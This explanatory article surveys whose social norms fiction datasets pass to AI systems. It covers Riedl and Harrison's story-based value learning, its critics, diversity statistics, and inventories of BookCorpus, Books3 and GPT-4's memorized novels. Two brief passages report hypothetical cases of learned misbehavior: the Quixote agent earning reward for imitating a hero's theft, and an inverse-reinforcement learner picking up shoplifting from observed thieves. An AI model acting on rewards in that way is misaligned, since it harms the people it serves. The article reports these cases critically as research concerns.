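# Whose norms fiction datasets encode when they are used to teach AI social behavior

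## What it means to teach an AI social behavior from fiction

AI systems learn how people behave, and how they ought to behave, partly from fiction. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on text that includes novels and other invented stories. Researchers have also built smaller systems that learn from labelled stories or earn rewards for acting like a story's hero, and some developers now generate new stories to teach AI social behavior. Any such collection, or fiction corpus, contains more of some authors, characters, places, periods and genres than of others, so a system that picks up social norms from it may pick up some people's norms more than other people's. Evidence can show how far this happens, but it can only partly settle what a fair collection would look like.

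### How a language model learns from text

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the words "The boy took the loaf and", the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually follows in the document, say "ran". It aims to reduce the negative logarithm of that probability, which is close to zero when the probability is near one and large when the probability is near zero. Developers repeat this over a very large collection of text. This first stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model.

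Nobody labels passages as right or wrong during pretraining, so a base model learns about conduct from patterns in the text, such as what characters do, what happens to them afterwards, and whether the narrator calls them "brave" or "sly". In Anthropic's *persona selection model*, an account of how AI assistants acquire their characters, researchers at the company argue that a model cannot predict text accurately without learning to simulate the people in it, including fictional ones. In a longer version, Anthropic compares the model to an actor or author who can produce many characters, one of which is the assistant that users talk to. If this is right, an assistant's manners could come partly from fictional characters as well as real people.

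A base model continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a set of questions with good answers. Post-training is everything after pretraining that shapes an assistant's behavior. It usually includes this kind of fine-tuning, as well as methods in which people compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers also make choices before pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how they filter out harmful material, delete duplicates and try to improve the mix of topics and sources, so pretraining data is never just whatever people happen to have written.

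Fiction enters this process, or the training of simpler systems, by four routes:

- Novels in pretraining data: the model predicts its way through fiction along with web pages, news and code.
- Stories with right-or-wrong labels: a system learns to tell approved acts from disapproved ones, as in work with the children's comic *Goofus and Gallant*.
- Rewards for imitating story characters: a software agent in a simulated world earns points when its actions match those in a story, as in the system Quixote.
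- Synthetic stories: a language model writes stories, and developers train a model on them, as Anthropic has done.

On the first route, models train on large amounts of fiction, and nobody chooses what they learn from it about social behavior. Books3, a collection of pirated books that Meta used to train its Llama models, holds roughly 60,000 works of fiction, according to an estimate from the journalist Alex Reisner cited in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* (Elkins, 2026). They range from works by Nobel Prize winners to self-published erotica and *Dungeons & Dragons* tie-ins. Court records show that developers badly wanted books but, as Elkins points out, not that fiction, rather than books in general, made the models better.

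The other three routes also bring in the norms of the people who apply the labels, decide which character the agent should copy, or write the instructions for the synthetic stories. Even a perfectly balanced set of authors would not remove these people's influence.

### What people do and what people approve

A norm is a shared expectation about behavior, so observing what people do is not enough to identify one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) illustrates this with tooth-brushing, which people do out of habit rather than because their neighbors expect it. Private beliefs about right and wrong are not enough either, since people often do what they think others expect of them.

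Psychologists distinguish two kinds of social norms. Descriptive norms concern what most people do, and injunctive norms concern what most people approve or disapprove of. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) showed how much the two can differ. The researchers put handbills on car windshields in a hospital garage and watched whether returning drivers littered. They alternated between a littered and a clean floor every two hours. Each driver also met a passer-by who was working for the researchers. When the passer-by simply walked past, 32 percent of drivers dropped their handbills in the littered garage and 14 percent did in the clean one. When the passer-by dropped a handbill in view, which drew attention to the state of the floor, the figures were 54 and 6 percent. Disapproval of littering was presumably the same throughout, while the evidence of what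 other people do, and how noticeable it was, varied.

A language model is trained on evidence of both kinds, and the stage of training seems to affect which kind its predictions reflect. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested 120 pairs of models, each pair a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer, on predicting 10,050 decisions by human players in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. Base models predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. People in such games bluff and retaliate, and the post-trained models predicted less of both. In one-shot games, with no history between the players, post-trained models predicted better by about four to one.

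The study concludes that post-training pulls models toward behavior people endorse and away from behavior people exhibit. This distinction only loosely matches the one between injunctive and descriptive norms. In the study's one-shot games, "normative" partly means close to Nash equilibrium (where no player gains by switching strategy alone), which is different from socially approved. None of the tests involved fiction, but the results give a reason to doubt that a norm learned from novels in pretraining will survive post-training unchanged.

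Descriptive norms are hard to learn from fiction because storytellers leave out the ordinary. Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, gives the example of a reporter covering a bank robbery, who includes what made it unusual and skips what all robberies share. A system that learns from many such reports may never learn what robberies have in common. Some children's books are an exception, since they are written to explain ordinary events such as a visit to the doctor or the first day of school. In most other fiction, how often an act occurs is a poor guide to how often it occurs in life. Murder, for example, is much more common in detective novels. Riedl nonetheless sees fiction as a promising way to teach values, because protagonists enact the values of their culture.

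### One story, several lessons

Detective novels also show why counting the acts in a story does not reveal which ones it endorses. A story depicts an act if the act occurs in it, and endorses the act if the telling presents it as right. Detective novels usually depict killing but almost never endorse it. Competent readers disagree about less clear cases, such as charming villains, unreliable narrators, and heroes who do wrong and prosper.

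In an invented example, a hungry boy steals a loaf from a baker's stall. The baker catches him, learns that the boy's little sister has not eaten since the day before, forgives him and tells him to keep the bread. The next morning the boy comes back, unasked, and sweeps the shop.

The text is compatible with several lessons. One reader will say the moral is that stealing is wrong, since there would otherwise be nothing to forgive. Another will say that need excuses theft. The story also supports the view that people who have bread owe some to people who don't, or that a wrongdoer should make amends by working. A reader interested only in descriptive norms could conclude that hungry children steal and that shopkeepers are lenient about it.

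The training method helps determine which of the story's norms a system learns. Pretraining on the story slightly raises the probability that forgiveness follows a child's theft, without labelling the theft itself right or wrong. An annotator who labels single acts must mark "takes the loaf" as acceptable or not, and if the label covers only that sentence, it leaves out the sister. Protagonist-based labelling, which treats what heroes do as approved and what villains do as disapproved, counts the theft as good conduct because the boy is the hero. An agent that earns points for repeating the boy's actions would earn some of them for stealing. With synthetic stories, a developer can ask for a version in which the baker explains a moral that the developer chose.

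So "the norms in a corpus" is shorthand. Stories supply material for norms, and the method of training does some of the selecting.

### Four skews, and what they depart from

The choice of stories still matters, because a skewed corpus could alter what a system learns about the stolen loaf. A skew is a departure from some stated baseline, and four kinds come up repeatedly. A demographic skew is in who appears in the stories or who wrote them, by gender, race, age, class and so on. A cultural skew means that some societies or languages supply more of the stories than others. An era skew favors some periods, and it arises easily because books out of copyright are free to copy. A genre skew favors some kinds of story, such as romance or fantasy. In one corpus, the thieves might nearly all be boys from a single ethnic group. The baker might forgive the boy in one country's stories and demand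 repayment from his family in another's. An older tale might end with the boy in a reformatory, while in a crime novel he might get away with the theft.

The definition needs the word "stated" because no collection is skewed in itself. The Cooperative Children's Book Center (CCBC), a library at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, counts how many of the children's and young adult books it receives are by or about people of color. Its counts include nonfiction, but they illustrate the difficulty. Social Justice Books, a book-review site, reproduces CCBC figures showing that 46 percent of the 2022 books had significant content about people of color.

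Is 46 percent too few? The U.S. Census Bureau's *United States* table puts the white, non-Hispanic share of the population at 56.1 percent in July 2025, which leaves 43.9 percent for everyone else. Against that baseline, people of color appear slightly more often than their numbers would predict. Among the same 2022 books, 40 percent had at least one author or illustrator of color, so against author shares the surplus is larger, and a critic might ask who is writing the difference. Against an even split, 46 percent falls short. (The CCBC's count for 2024, as Dickinson reports in *CCBC's Diversity Statistics show promising growth in diverse children's books in 2024*, came to 51 percent.)

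The result can depend as much on the counting rule as on the baseline. CCBC's *How do you do your analysis* explains that a book counts as "about" a group if a significant secondary character belongs to it. If only primary characters count, the 2022 figure drops to 39 percent, which is below the population share and almost equal to the share of creators (1,362 books against 1,364).

A single total also conceals large differences between groups. For the 3,638 books of 2025, the CCBC figures and the census compare as follows.

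| Group | Books about the group | Books by the group | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 13.5% | 10.9% | 13.5% |
| Asian | 11.9% | 18.5% | 6.9% |
| Latine / Hispanic | 7.0% | 11.0% | 20.5% |

The share of characters and subjects who are Black matches the Black share of the population to the decimal place. The Asian share is higher than in the census but lower than among creators. The Latine share is lower than both, at about a third of the Latine share of the population. The columns are not strictly comparable, because the census figures for Black and Asian residents leave out people of more than one race, while the CCBC counts a multiracial character in each relevant group. This difference could change a close result such as the one for Black characters, but it could not close the gap for Latine characters.

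There is less to argue about with gender because population share is nearly the same as an even split: women and girls make up 50.9 percent of the US population.

Elsewhere the choice of baseline is a value judgment, and more counting will not settle disagreements about it. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, found that "representative" has meant typical, proportionate or inclusive, and that each meaning has different practical and ethical consequences. Someone who wants stories to mirror a country will choose population shares. Someone worried that outsiders are doing the describing will prefer author shares. Someone who thinks a learner needs many varied examples of every group will favor an even split, because under population shares a group that makes up 2 percent of the population would supply 2 percent of the characters, perhaps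 too few to show that its members differ from one another. The objections are that an even split misdescribes society and that somebody must first decide which groups get a share. Chasalow and Levy recall a Borges story in which the founders of a congress of all humanity cannot settle whether one delegate represents cattlemen, Uruguayans or men with red beards.

Ideals can become part of a baseline without anyone noticing. *Middletown*, a famous 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, became known as a portrait of ordinary America. But the study had looked for a town with a small Black and foreign-born population, and it left Black pupils' answers out of a table of schoolchildren's opinions, one of which concerned the superiority of the white race.

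When a language model has users in most countries, it is also unclear which population "population share" refers to. A corpus that matched the US census perfectly would still be overwhelmingly American. Matching the era of a model's users is even harder, because all text comes from the past and no one can sample the norms of the people who will use the model in ten years.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

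Five kinds of evidence bear on whose norms a system acquires. Arguments from philosophy, literary study and computer science concern whether stories carry a culture's norms and what a machine would need to extract them. Inventories of datasets list which books they contain, who wrote them and when. Content analyses, in which researchers systematically code what a set of books or films contains, can establish who acts, who suffers and who gets rewarded, and how this differs between cultures and periods, but not what a model learns from it.

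Training experiments are the most direct test of transfer, the passage of a skew from training text into a model's behavior, whether the skew is weakened, unchanged, amplified or altered in kind. Researchers change the text, hold the rest of the training as constant as they can, and measure what changes in the model's output or conduct. These experiments often use small models or narrow tasks, because retraining a leading model for each comparison would cost too much. In audits, researchers prompt a finished model many times and look for patterns in its answers. This reveals the norms that users meet, but seldom which texts or which stage of training produced them.

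## The argument that stories carry a culture's norms, and its critics

In 2016 Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed that machines could learn how to behave from stories, much as adults expect children to. Their paper, *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), puts forward an argument that has four steps:

1. An AI system that pursues a goal without regard for human values may harm people, so it needs those values.
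2. Programmers cannot write out a complete list of human values, so the system has to learn them.
3. Stories reflect the culture they come from, and they show both proper and improper behavior.
4. A system that can read and understand stories can therefore learn the values "tacitly held by the culture from which the stories originate".

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Riedl and Harrison, quoted in R&D World's *Reading Robots May Learn Society's Ways*, call stories "necessarily reflections of the culture and society that they were produced in", whether the storyteller wants to inform, educate or entertain. Much of what stories reflect is implicit. For example, a novelist may show two characters waiting for a table at a restaurant without stating any rule about it.

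Riedl uses the term "machine enculturation" for the broader project of instilling norms, customs, values and etiquette in computers, so that they relate to people more readily and avoid harming them or disrupting social life. He argues that humanity has no user manual for a computer to scan, but does have the collected fiction of its many cultures. Enculturation, however, means only that a machine will come to resemble the members of some culture, and children who grow up in a culture absorb its prejudices along with its manners.

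The early demonstrations tested much less than this. In the 2016 Science Friday radio interview *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong*, Riedl said he eventually hoped to feed a whole society's books, films and television into a computer. But Quixote, the system he and Harrison had built, learned from short, literal accounts of errands such as collecting a prescription, which are closer to instructions than to fiction. Riedl conceded in WABE's *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values* that AI could not yet truly understand novels and films. Language models have since removed much of that obstacle because they can follow a plot and suggest a moral. It is harder to establish what even a competent reader could learn about a culture's norms from its fiction.

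### Cultivation and symbolic annihilation

Media researchers had made a related argument about human audiences decades earlier. George Gerbner's cultivation theory holds that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the real world as television portrays it. In *Living with Television* (1976), Gerbner and Larry Gross combined counts of violence in American programs with surveys of viewers. Heavy viewers were more likely than light viewers to overestimate their chances of encountering violence, and less likely to say that most people can be trusted.

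Television viewing is only weakly correlated with holding beliefs that match what television portrays. Michael Morgan and James Shanahan pooled two decades of cultivation studies in 1997 and found an average correlation of about 0.09, which means viewing accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in beliefs. The correlation also does not show that television caused the beliefs, since frightened people may stay in and watch more of it. Cultivation researchers reply that nearly everyone in these surveys grew up with television, so comparing heavy with light viewers understates its effect.

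Gerbner also coined the phrase "symbolic annihilation", which the sociologist Gaye Tuchman made famous in *The Symbolic Annihilation of Women by the Mass Media* (1978). She used it to describe how the media left women out, condemned them and trivialized them. Women made up more than 40 percent of the American labor force at the time, but few of the women on television had jobs, and programs tended to disparage those who did. On this view, audiences learn who matters from who is missing, even if no character says so.

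Researchers who count the characters in children's books or films usually rely on some version of these ideas, because a count matters more if audiences learn from what they see. Riedl and Harrison's argument depends on a different assumption, that stories reflect a culture's values, whereas Gerbner thought that stories also shape what people believe. Tuchman's case shows how selective the reflection can be. A machine trained on American television of the 1970s might have learned what many Americans approved of in women, but it would have been badly wrong about what American women did.

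It is unclear how far cultivation carries over to language models. Viewers can learn from daily life that most streets are quiet, but a model has only its data, so fiction could influence it more. On the other hand, those data also include crime statistics, which could offset the influence of crime dramas.

### Stories are about exceptions

Riedl cites the psychologist Jerome Bruner for the idea that stories encode a culture's values, but Bruner's work also supports an objection. In *The Narrative Construction of Reality* (1991), he named one feature of narrative "canonicity and breach", meaning that a story worth telling departs from a familiar script. Such a story leaves out the ordinary part, as with Riedl's bank robberies. Bruner added that the breaches are themselves conventional, with stock figures such as the betrayed wife and the fleeced innocent, so even the exceptions in a fiction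 corpus partly follow literary habit. Plot also adds to the distortion. Elkins argues that events in fiction have to surprise readers and yet seem inevitable afterwards, while events in ordinary life do not.

Riedl replies that a reader can infer the rule from the exception. If a dinner party falls silent because a guest licks his plate, then guests do not normally lick their plates. Bruner similarly thought that a breach makes sense only against a norm.

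This is a good reply when the story marks the breach, for example with a gasp or an apology. But a reader can infer only what is usual this way. In the invented story of the stolen loaf, the surprising act is the baker's forgiveness, so a reader would infer that bakers do not usually forgive thieves. That may be true, but most readers would say that the story presents the baker as admirable. Kind acts can breach expectations as much as cruel ones, so a reader who wants to learn what a culture approves of must already be able to tell kindness from cruelty.

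Riedl's other remedy is to ask people for ordinary stories. In Conn's interview *Ethics And Creativity In Artificial Intelligence*, he explains that his team asked many people to describe common activities, such as catching an airplane, and then looked for the elements their accounts shared. This probably works because people answering such a request are not trying to be interesting. But it gives up one advantage of using stories that Harrison described to WABE, which is that many already exist.

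### Villains, antiheroes and satire

Ira Flatow, the host of Science Friday, suggested to Riedl that a machine watching television would think everything was about shooting. Riedl answered that machine learning picks out the most prevalent patterns, and that stories about antiheroes are a small minority of those a society produces, so a machine should mostly learn the values that most stories share. He added that villains tend to get what they deserve, which lets a learner connect bad conduct with bad outcomes. He opposed hand-picking the stories because whoever chose them might unintentionally reinforce some behavior.

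The appeal to prevalence, which treats what most stories show as the norm, is hard to reconcile with the reply about exceptions, which treats what a story shows as a departure from the norm. A learner applying the appeal to prevalence to crime fiction would wrongly conclude that murder is normal, while one applying the reply about exceptions would correctly conclude that it is not.

A story's outcome is not a reliable guide to its norms either. In *King Lear*, Cordelia refuses to flatter her father, loses her inheritance and dies. A system trained to infer norms from endings would learn from the play that honesty is a mistake.

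Satire is an even harder case for the argument that stories carry norms. The narrator of Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729) recommends that the Irish poor sell their babies as food, and Swift never says in the text that the proposal is ironic. Readers get the joke because they already know that eating babies is monstrous, so they can hardly be learning that norm from the text.

The best reply is that a language model's training data can also include study guides and reviews that explain Swift's satire, and many documents in which people protect babies. This answers the objection for famous works and uncontroversial norms, but it helps less with obscure satires, or on subjects where members of the culture disagree about whether the author was joking.

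### Whose values an author puts into a story

Riedl told Science Friday that authors cannot help encoding their own values in what their protagonists do, which is partly why he trusts stories. But those values are not necessarily the culture's. People who never learned to write may share the culture fully and leave no trace in its novels. Published authors had the education, time and contacts to publish, and editors, producers and sometimes censors then chose among them.

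Defenders can argue that a story may represent a culture regardless of who first wrote it, because many people chose to buy the novel or generations of listeners chose to retell the folktale. This argument is stronger for folktales than for novels, because the people who buy novels are also a particular group. Popularity also doesn't prove approval, since audiences enjoy stories about conduct they would never approve of.

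Riedl's answer is to collect stories from each society in which a machine will operate. He told Conn that researchers could also look at subcultures, such as inner cities and rural areas. That would help a robot that works in one town, but a chatbot with users in most countries has no single society to collect stories from. The people who tell stories within each subculture are also unrepresentative of it.

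Delphi, a system trained to answer moral questions such as whether killing a bear to save a child is acceptable, gives some idea of how closely a model may follow its sources. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its training data was 1.7 million moral judgments, mainly from educated white Americans doing paid online tasks. *Does Moral Code have a Moral Code?* (2022) gave Delphi standard morality questionnaires and found that, despite some inconsistencies, its answers tended to mirror the moral principles associated with its annotators' demographic groups. Those annotators stated their judgments outright, however, while a novelist's values reach a model less directly, mixed with those of characters the novelist may despise.

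### From what a culture approves to what is right

Even if a machine overcame all these difficulties and learned exactly what a culture approves of, it would still face a problem that David Hume raised in 1739, which is that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. The fact that a culture's stories reward obedient wives does not entail that wives ought to obey. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as "whatever a culture's stories reward is right", which this example gives us good reason to reject. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies Hume's argument to every method that learns values from data. People may prefer one option to another out of conviction, whim, conformity or misunderstanding, and more records of what they chose cannot establish what they ought to have chosen.

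Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, criticize inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches others act and infers what rewards would explain their actions. They imagine a shop selling a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to the customer. Buying it yields a gain of 30, while stealing it yields 60, minus a penalty of 100 if the shop catches the thief. Stealing therefore pays better on average than buying whenever the chance of getting caught is below about 30 percent. A system that learns from such thieves will learn to shoplift. A system that observes only good behavior may learn what to do without learning why.

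Riedl points out that stories can make characters' thoughts explicit, so a story about an honest customer can include her reasons. Whether a system learns those reasons depends on the training method. Quixote, for example, earned rewards for actions similar to those in its stories. In a comment reproduced in the forum post *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl said that Quixote had not learned "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal".

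*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) criticizes an earlier version of Delphi, arguing that popular approval is a poor substitute for reasons. It gives the example of a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close. Averaging worked there because the ox had an actual weight to estimate. An average of moral opinions often reflects the status quo, and in parts of Europe a majority holds anti-Roma views. Delphi's developers had presented it as a description of people's judgments, but Talat and colleagues answer that a system that gives users moral verdicts is prescribing, whatever its developers intend. They also argue that moral views change through debate and dissent, which a system built on existing judgments cuts short.

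Fiction may record dissent better than a survey would. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* attacked slavery in 1852, when it was legal across the American South, and a fiction corpus can preserve such protests. But a learner that keeps only the most common values would discard them, which is a drawback of Riedl's answer about antiheroes.

The system in Olson and Forbus's *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) records how common a behavior is separately from whether it is permissible, so it can represent both that people sometimes steal and that stealing is impermissible. Its training sentences included 100 that stated norms outright, half about what people do and half about what they should do, and it then answered all 94 test questions correctly. Another 135 sentences checked that it did not find norms where none had been stated. One of these was "Karli yelled in the library", and fiction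 consists largely of such sentences. Olson and Forbus leave learning from stories to future work. They also warn that their system cannot critically evaluate the norms it learns, so it has no way to reject outdated gender standards or racial stereotypes.

Supporters of enculturation can reply that they never claimed to teach moral truth. Riedl told Conn that teaching robots ethics really means helping them avoid conflict with society. That is a sensible aim for a robot standing in line at a pharmacy, but a worse one if the society expects the pharmacist to turn some customers away because of their ethnicity.

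Jiang and colleagues offer a more ambitious reply, based on John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium. In this process, people revise their principles to fit their judgments about cases, and their judgments to fit their principles. For machines, this would mean learning the detail of everyday morality from many people's judgments and using principles of justice to correct the prejudices those people share. Jiang and colleagues concede that crowdsourced judgments contain such prejudices, and that Delphi implements only the first part, learning from judgments.

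Developers who train a machine on stories still have to choose its principles. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) notes that most people cheat a little, so a machine that reflects observed behavior will learn to cheat a little. If its trainers filter out the cheating, its norms rest on their own principles, which they then have to state and justify. Similarly, a machine may learn wicked behavior from wicked stories, but if developers remove those stories, they can no longer claim that it simply learned its culture's values.

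### What children learn from moral tales

Psychologists have tested on children whether a story teaches its intended lesson. One of Riedl's examples of a story that passes on values is the tale of young George Washington, who admits to chopping down his father's cherry tree. In *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?*, Lee, Talwar and colleagues (2014) tested that tale and three others on 268 children aged three to seven. Each child played a game of identifying toys by their sounds. The experimenter then told the child not to peek at a toy on the table and left the room. Most children peeked. The experimenter came back, read the child a story and asked whether the child had peeked.

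Children who heard "Pinocchio" or "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" were no more truthful than those who heard "The Tortoise and the Hare", which has nothing to do with lying. Children who heard "George Washington and the Cherry Tree" were about three times as likely to confess as children who heard the others. In that story the father praises the boy for confessing, whereas the other two honesty tales punish the liar. When the researchers rewrote the Washington story to stress the bad consequences of lying, its effect disappeared. All three honesty tales endorse the same norm, so a content analysis that coded only their morals would not have revealed the difference.

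The choice of characters can matter too. *Do Storybooks With Anthropomorphized Animal Characters Promote Prosocial Behaviors in Young Children?* (Larsen, Lee and Ganea, 2018) reports an experiment with nearly 100 children aged four to six. Each child received ten stickers and could secretly give some to a child who would get none. The child then heard a story about a raccoon who learns to share, the same story with human characters, or an unrelated book about seeds. Afterwards, each child received ten more stickers and could share again. Giving rose after the human story and fell after both the animal story and the seed book. Among children who heard the animal story, those who thought of the animals as more like people gave more.

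Each group had roughly thirty children, who were tested right after the reading, so this is modest evidence about sharing in general. Still, both studies give reason to doubt that a story's moral predicts its effect.

These studies of children are an imperfect guide to how language models learn. Most of the children probably already knew that adults disapprove of lying and approve of sharing, so the stories may have changed their motivation more than their knowledge. Confessing risked embarrassment, and giving away stickers meant having fewer, while a model predicting the next word faces no comparable loss. The children also heard a single story once from an adult in the room, whereas a language model trains on an enormous number of documents. There is also no obvious reason for a model to learn more from human characters than from raccoons. If stories have more effect when their characters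 resemble the learner, an AI assistant might be most affected by stories about AI.

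## Inventories of fiction datasets: whose books, which genres, which years

What a model can learn from fiction depends on which stories its developers collected. Researchers have reconstructed the lists of books in a few older datasets. Most current models have no public list, so the evidence comes from court records and from tests of which novels a model can complete from memory.

### BookCorpus and its free novels

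BookCorpus, the best-documented fiction dataset, is also one of the smallest. Researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT built it by downloading free novels from Smashwords, a site for self-published ebooks. They wanted text for a system that matched film dialogue with sentences in novels, but developers of language models soon began using the dataset too. OpenAI trained the first GPT on it, and Google trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on BookCorpus plus Wikipedia, as Roland and So recount in *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026).

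BookCorpus's creators reported 11,038 books in 16 genres and little else. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, examined the original files and found at most 7,185 distinct books. The rest were copies, because the same novel often sat in several genre folders. The 2,930 duplicated novels make up 41 percent of the distinct books but 61 percent of the files. Training a model once on every file could therefore mean training it three times on a teen vampire romance but only once on a novel filed just under mystery.

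Other books were missing or incomplete. Bandy and Vincent found 98 empty files and another 655 that fell short of the creators' 20,000-word minimum, which suggests that they were cut off. This matters for teaching norms because a truncated novel may show wrongdoing without its consequences.

The genre shares look like this beside everything that Smashwords listed in 2021:

| Genre | BookCorpus | All of Smashwords, 2021 |
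|---|---|---|
| Romance | 26.1% | 16.0% |
| Fantasy | 13.6% | 10.6% |
| Science fiction | 7.5% | 7.8% |
| Vampires | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Literature | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Historical | 1.6% | 4.5% |

The BookCorpus column counts duplicates, and the two columns are about seven years apart, so small differences mean little. Vampire books, for example, were probably moved to another category. The surplus of romance is large enough to take seriously, but it is relative to Smashwords, which is itself a particular market. Bandy and Vincent suggest that romance is common among free ebooks because it sells well among self-published ones.

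The datasheet raises concerns about what a model might learn from the romance novels and cites one, *The Cop and the Girl from the Coffee Shop*, which is tagged "alpha male" and "submissive female" on Smashwords. Nobody coded the contents of the other romances for the datasheet, so the genre shares show what kinds of stories a model was trained on but only hint at the norms in them.

Even a neutral-looking rule for choosing books can reverse a skew. Across Smashwords as a whole, books with Christianity as a subject outnumbered books with Islam as a subject by about two to one. In BookCorpusOpen, a 2020 replica of BookCorpus, Islam came out ahead, 229 to 154. The person who built the replica had no religious criterion and simply took free books. (A subject tag doesn't reveal the author's viewpoint, and an atheist can write a book about Islam.)

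BookCorpus has no information about its authors' race, gender or nationality. It may also depend heavily on a few authors. Among the free books on Smashwords in 2021, the most prolific 10 percent of authors had written 59 percent of the words.

### Books3

In 2020 the independent developer Shawn Presser released Books3, which is much larger and closer to the stock of an ordinary bookshop. He made it from Bibliotik, a pirate site, because he wanted small developers to have training data as good as OpenAI's. The entries had no titles or author names, so Reisner (2023), in *Revealed*, extracted ISBNs from the text and looked them up, identifying more than 170,000 of roughly 190,000 entries.

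About a third of the identified titles were fiction, and most of the collection dated from the previous 20 years. More than 30,000 titles came from Penguin Random House, 14,000 from HarperCollins and 7,000 from Macmillan. Reisner found 33 books by Margaret Atwood, at least nine by Haruki Murakami and 102 pulp novels by L. Ron Hubbard. That balance reflects what people had uploaded to Bibliotik rather than a planned curriculum. The entries Reisner could not identify may include a higher share of self-published books, which often lack ISBNs.

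Meta, the research group EleutherAI, and the financial company Bloomberg all trained models on Books3. A Danish anti-piracy group forced the dataset offline in July 2023, but copies had already spread, according to Quartz's *The pipeline that fed creative work into AI systems*.

### Which novels GPT-4 had memorized

OpenAI has never published a list of the books used to train GPT-4, so Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, tested the model itself. They drew 100 short passages from each of 571 works of English-language fiction, choosing passages that contained exactly one name. They masked the name and asked GPT-4 to supply it. For example, GPT-4 correctly gave "Okonkwo" as the name missing before "and his family went to the farm with baskets of seed-yams" in a passage from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*.

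The passages give almost no clue to the name. One of the researchers tried the task without looking anything up and got none right, and answering "Mary" every time would have scored 0.6 percent. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model has memorized at least parts of a book. GPT-4 scored 98 percent on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76 percent on the first *Harry Potter* novel. The averages by category were much lower:

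| Category | Names GPT-4 got right |
|---|---|
| Classics from before 1923 | 24.4% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% |
| Horror | 5.4% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% |
| Action and spy novels | 3.2% |
| Mystery and crime | 2.9% |
| Romance | 2.9% |
| Pulitzer Prize nominees | 2.6% |
| English-language fiction from outside the US and UK | 2.0% |
| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% |

The gap between Black authors and Pulitzer nominees is less than one percentage point, too small to treat the bottom of the table as a finding about race. The large gap is between two categories and all the others. Even the science fiction and fantasy score rests on few books, since the 99 works of genre fiction cover five genres, and a handful of famous series could account for much of the score.

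Popularity seems to explain most of the pattern. Among books from before 1928, GPT-4's score correlated strongly with how often sentences from the book appeared on the web (0.70 to 0.84, depending on the search tool). The correlation was weaker for later books (0.21 to 0.41). Many of the web copies were short quotations on review sites and in study guides, so teachers who assign a novel may indirectly increase its presence in training data. GPT-4 could also have learned a passage from these quotations without processing the whole book, and Chang and colleagues do not claim that it processed whole books.

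Romance is the largest genre in BookCorpus but ranks near the bottom in this test. Both results can be true because memorization depends on how often a model sees the same sentence, while a norm can recur in thousands of novels that share no sentences. A model might therefore learn the conventions of romance thoroughly without being able to name any of its heroines. The test is better at identifying famous books than influential genres.

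Chang and colleagues did find one sign of influence beyond the memorized books. When GPT-4 guessed a name wrong, it was about four times as likely to offer one typical of its best-remembered novels as one typical of its least-remembered. But this finding is about names and doesn't measure norms, and they call any claim about the values of memorized texts speculative.

Newer models also memorize books unevenly. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized the first *Harry Potter* novel and *1984* almost entirely. For Junot Díaz's story collection *Drown*, the study's measure of memorized text was 0.37 percent.

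### How copyright decides the era

*Alice* is out of copyright, which partly explains why the web contains so much of it. In the United States a book generally leaves copyright 95 years after publication, so in 2026 books from 1930 and earlier are free to copy. Developers who want to avoid infringement therefore end up with old novels.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) presents eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Models trained on it performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size. Most of its older books come from library scans and Project Gutenberg, a volunteer-run site with over 75,000 digitized books, and the US public-domain cutoff was 1929 when the collection was compiled. Its modern books come mainly from repositories of open-access scholarship and textbooks, so it includes recent chemistry but very few recent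 novels. A model trained on it has to learn about present-day manners mostly from sources such as programmers' forums and video transcripts.

Harvard's Institutional Books is the clearest case of an era skew because its compilers measured it. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes the release of 983,004 public-domain volumes that Google had scanned at Harvard Library. The compilers could date about two-thirds of the wider scanned collection, and 89 percent of those volumes came from between 1820 and 1920. They warn users about the racism, sexism and colonial attitudes in the texts. English supplies 44 percent of the tokens, German 17 percent and French 14 percent, so the collection is less dominated by English than many modern datasets but still overwhelmingly European.

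It is hard to say how much of the Harvard collection is fiction, because the "Language and literature" class, which accounts for 24 percent of the volumes, also includes grammars and criticism. Library records don't settle the question either. Underwood's *How to find English-language fiction, poetry, and drama in HathiTrust* reports that fewer than 40 percent of the English-language novels from before 1923 in HathiTrust, a large shared library of scanned books, are tagged as fiction. Some researchers want the old norms. For that reason, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, drew almost 98 percent of their training text from Harvard's books.

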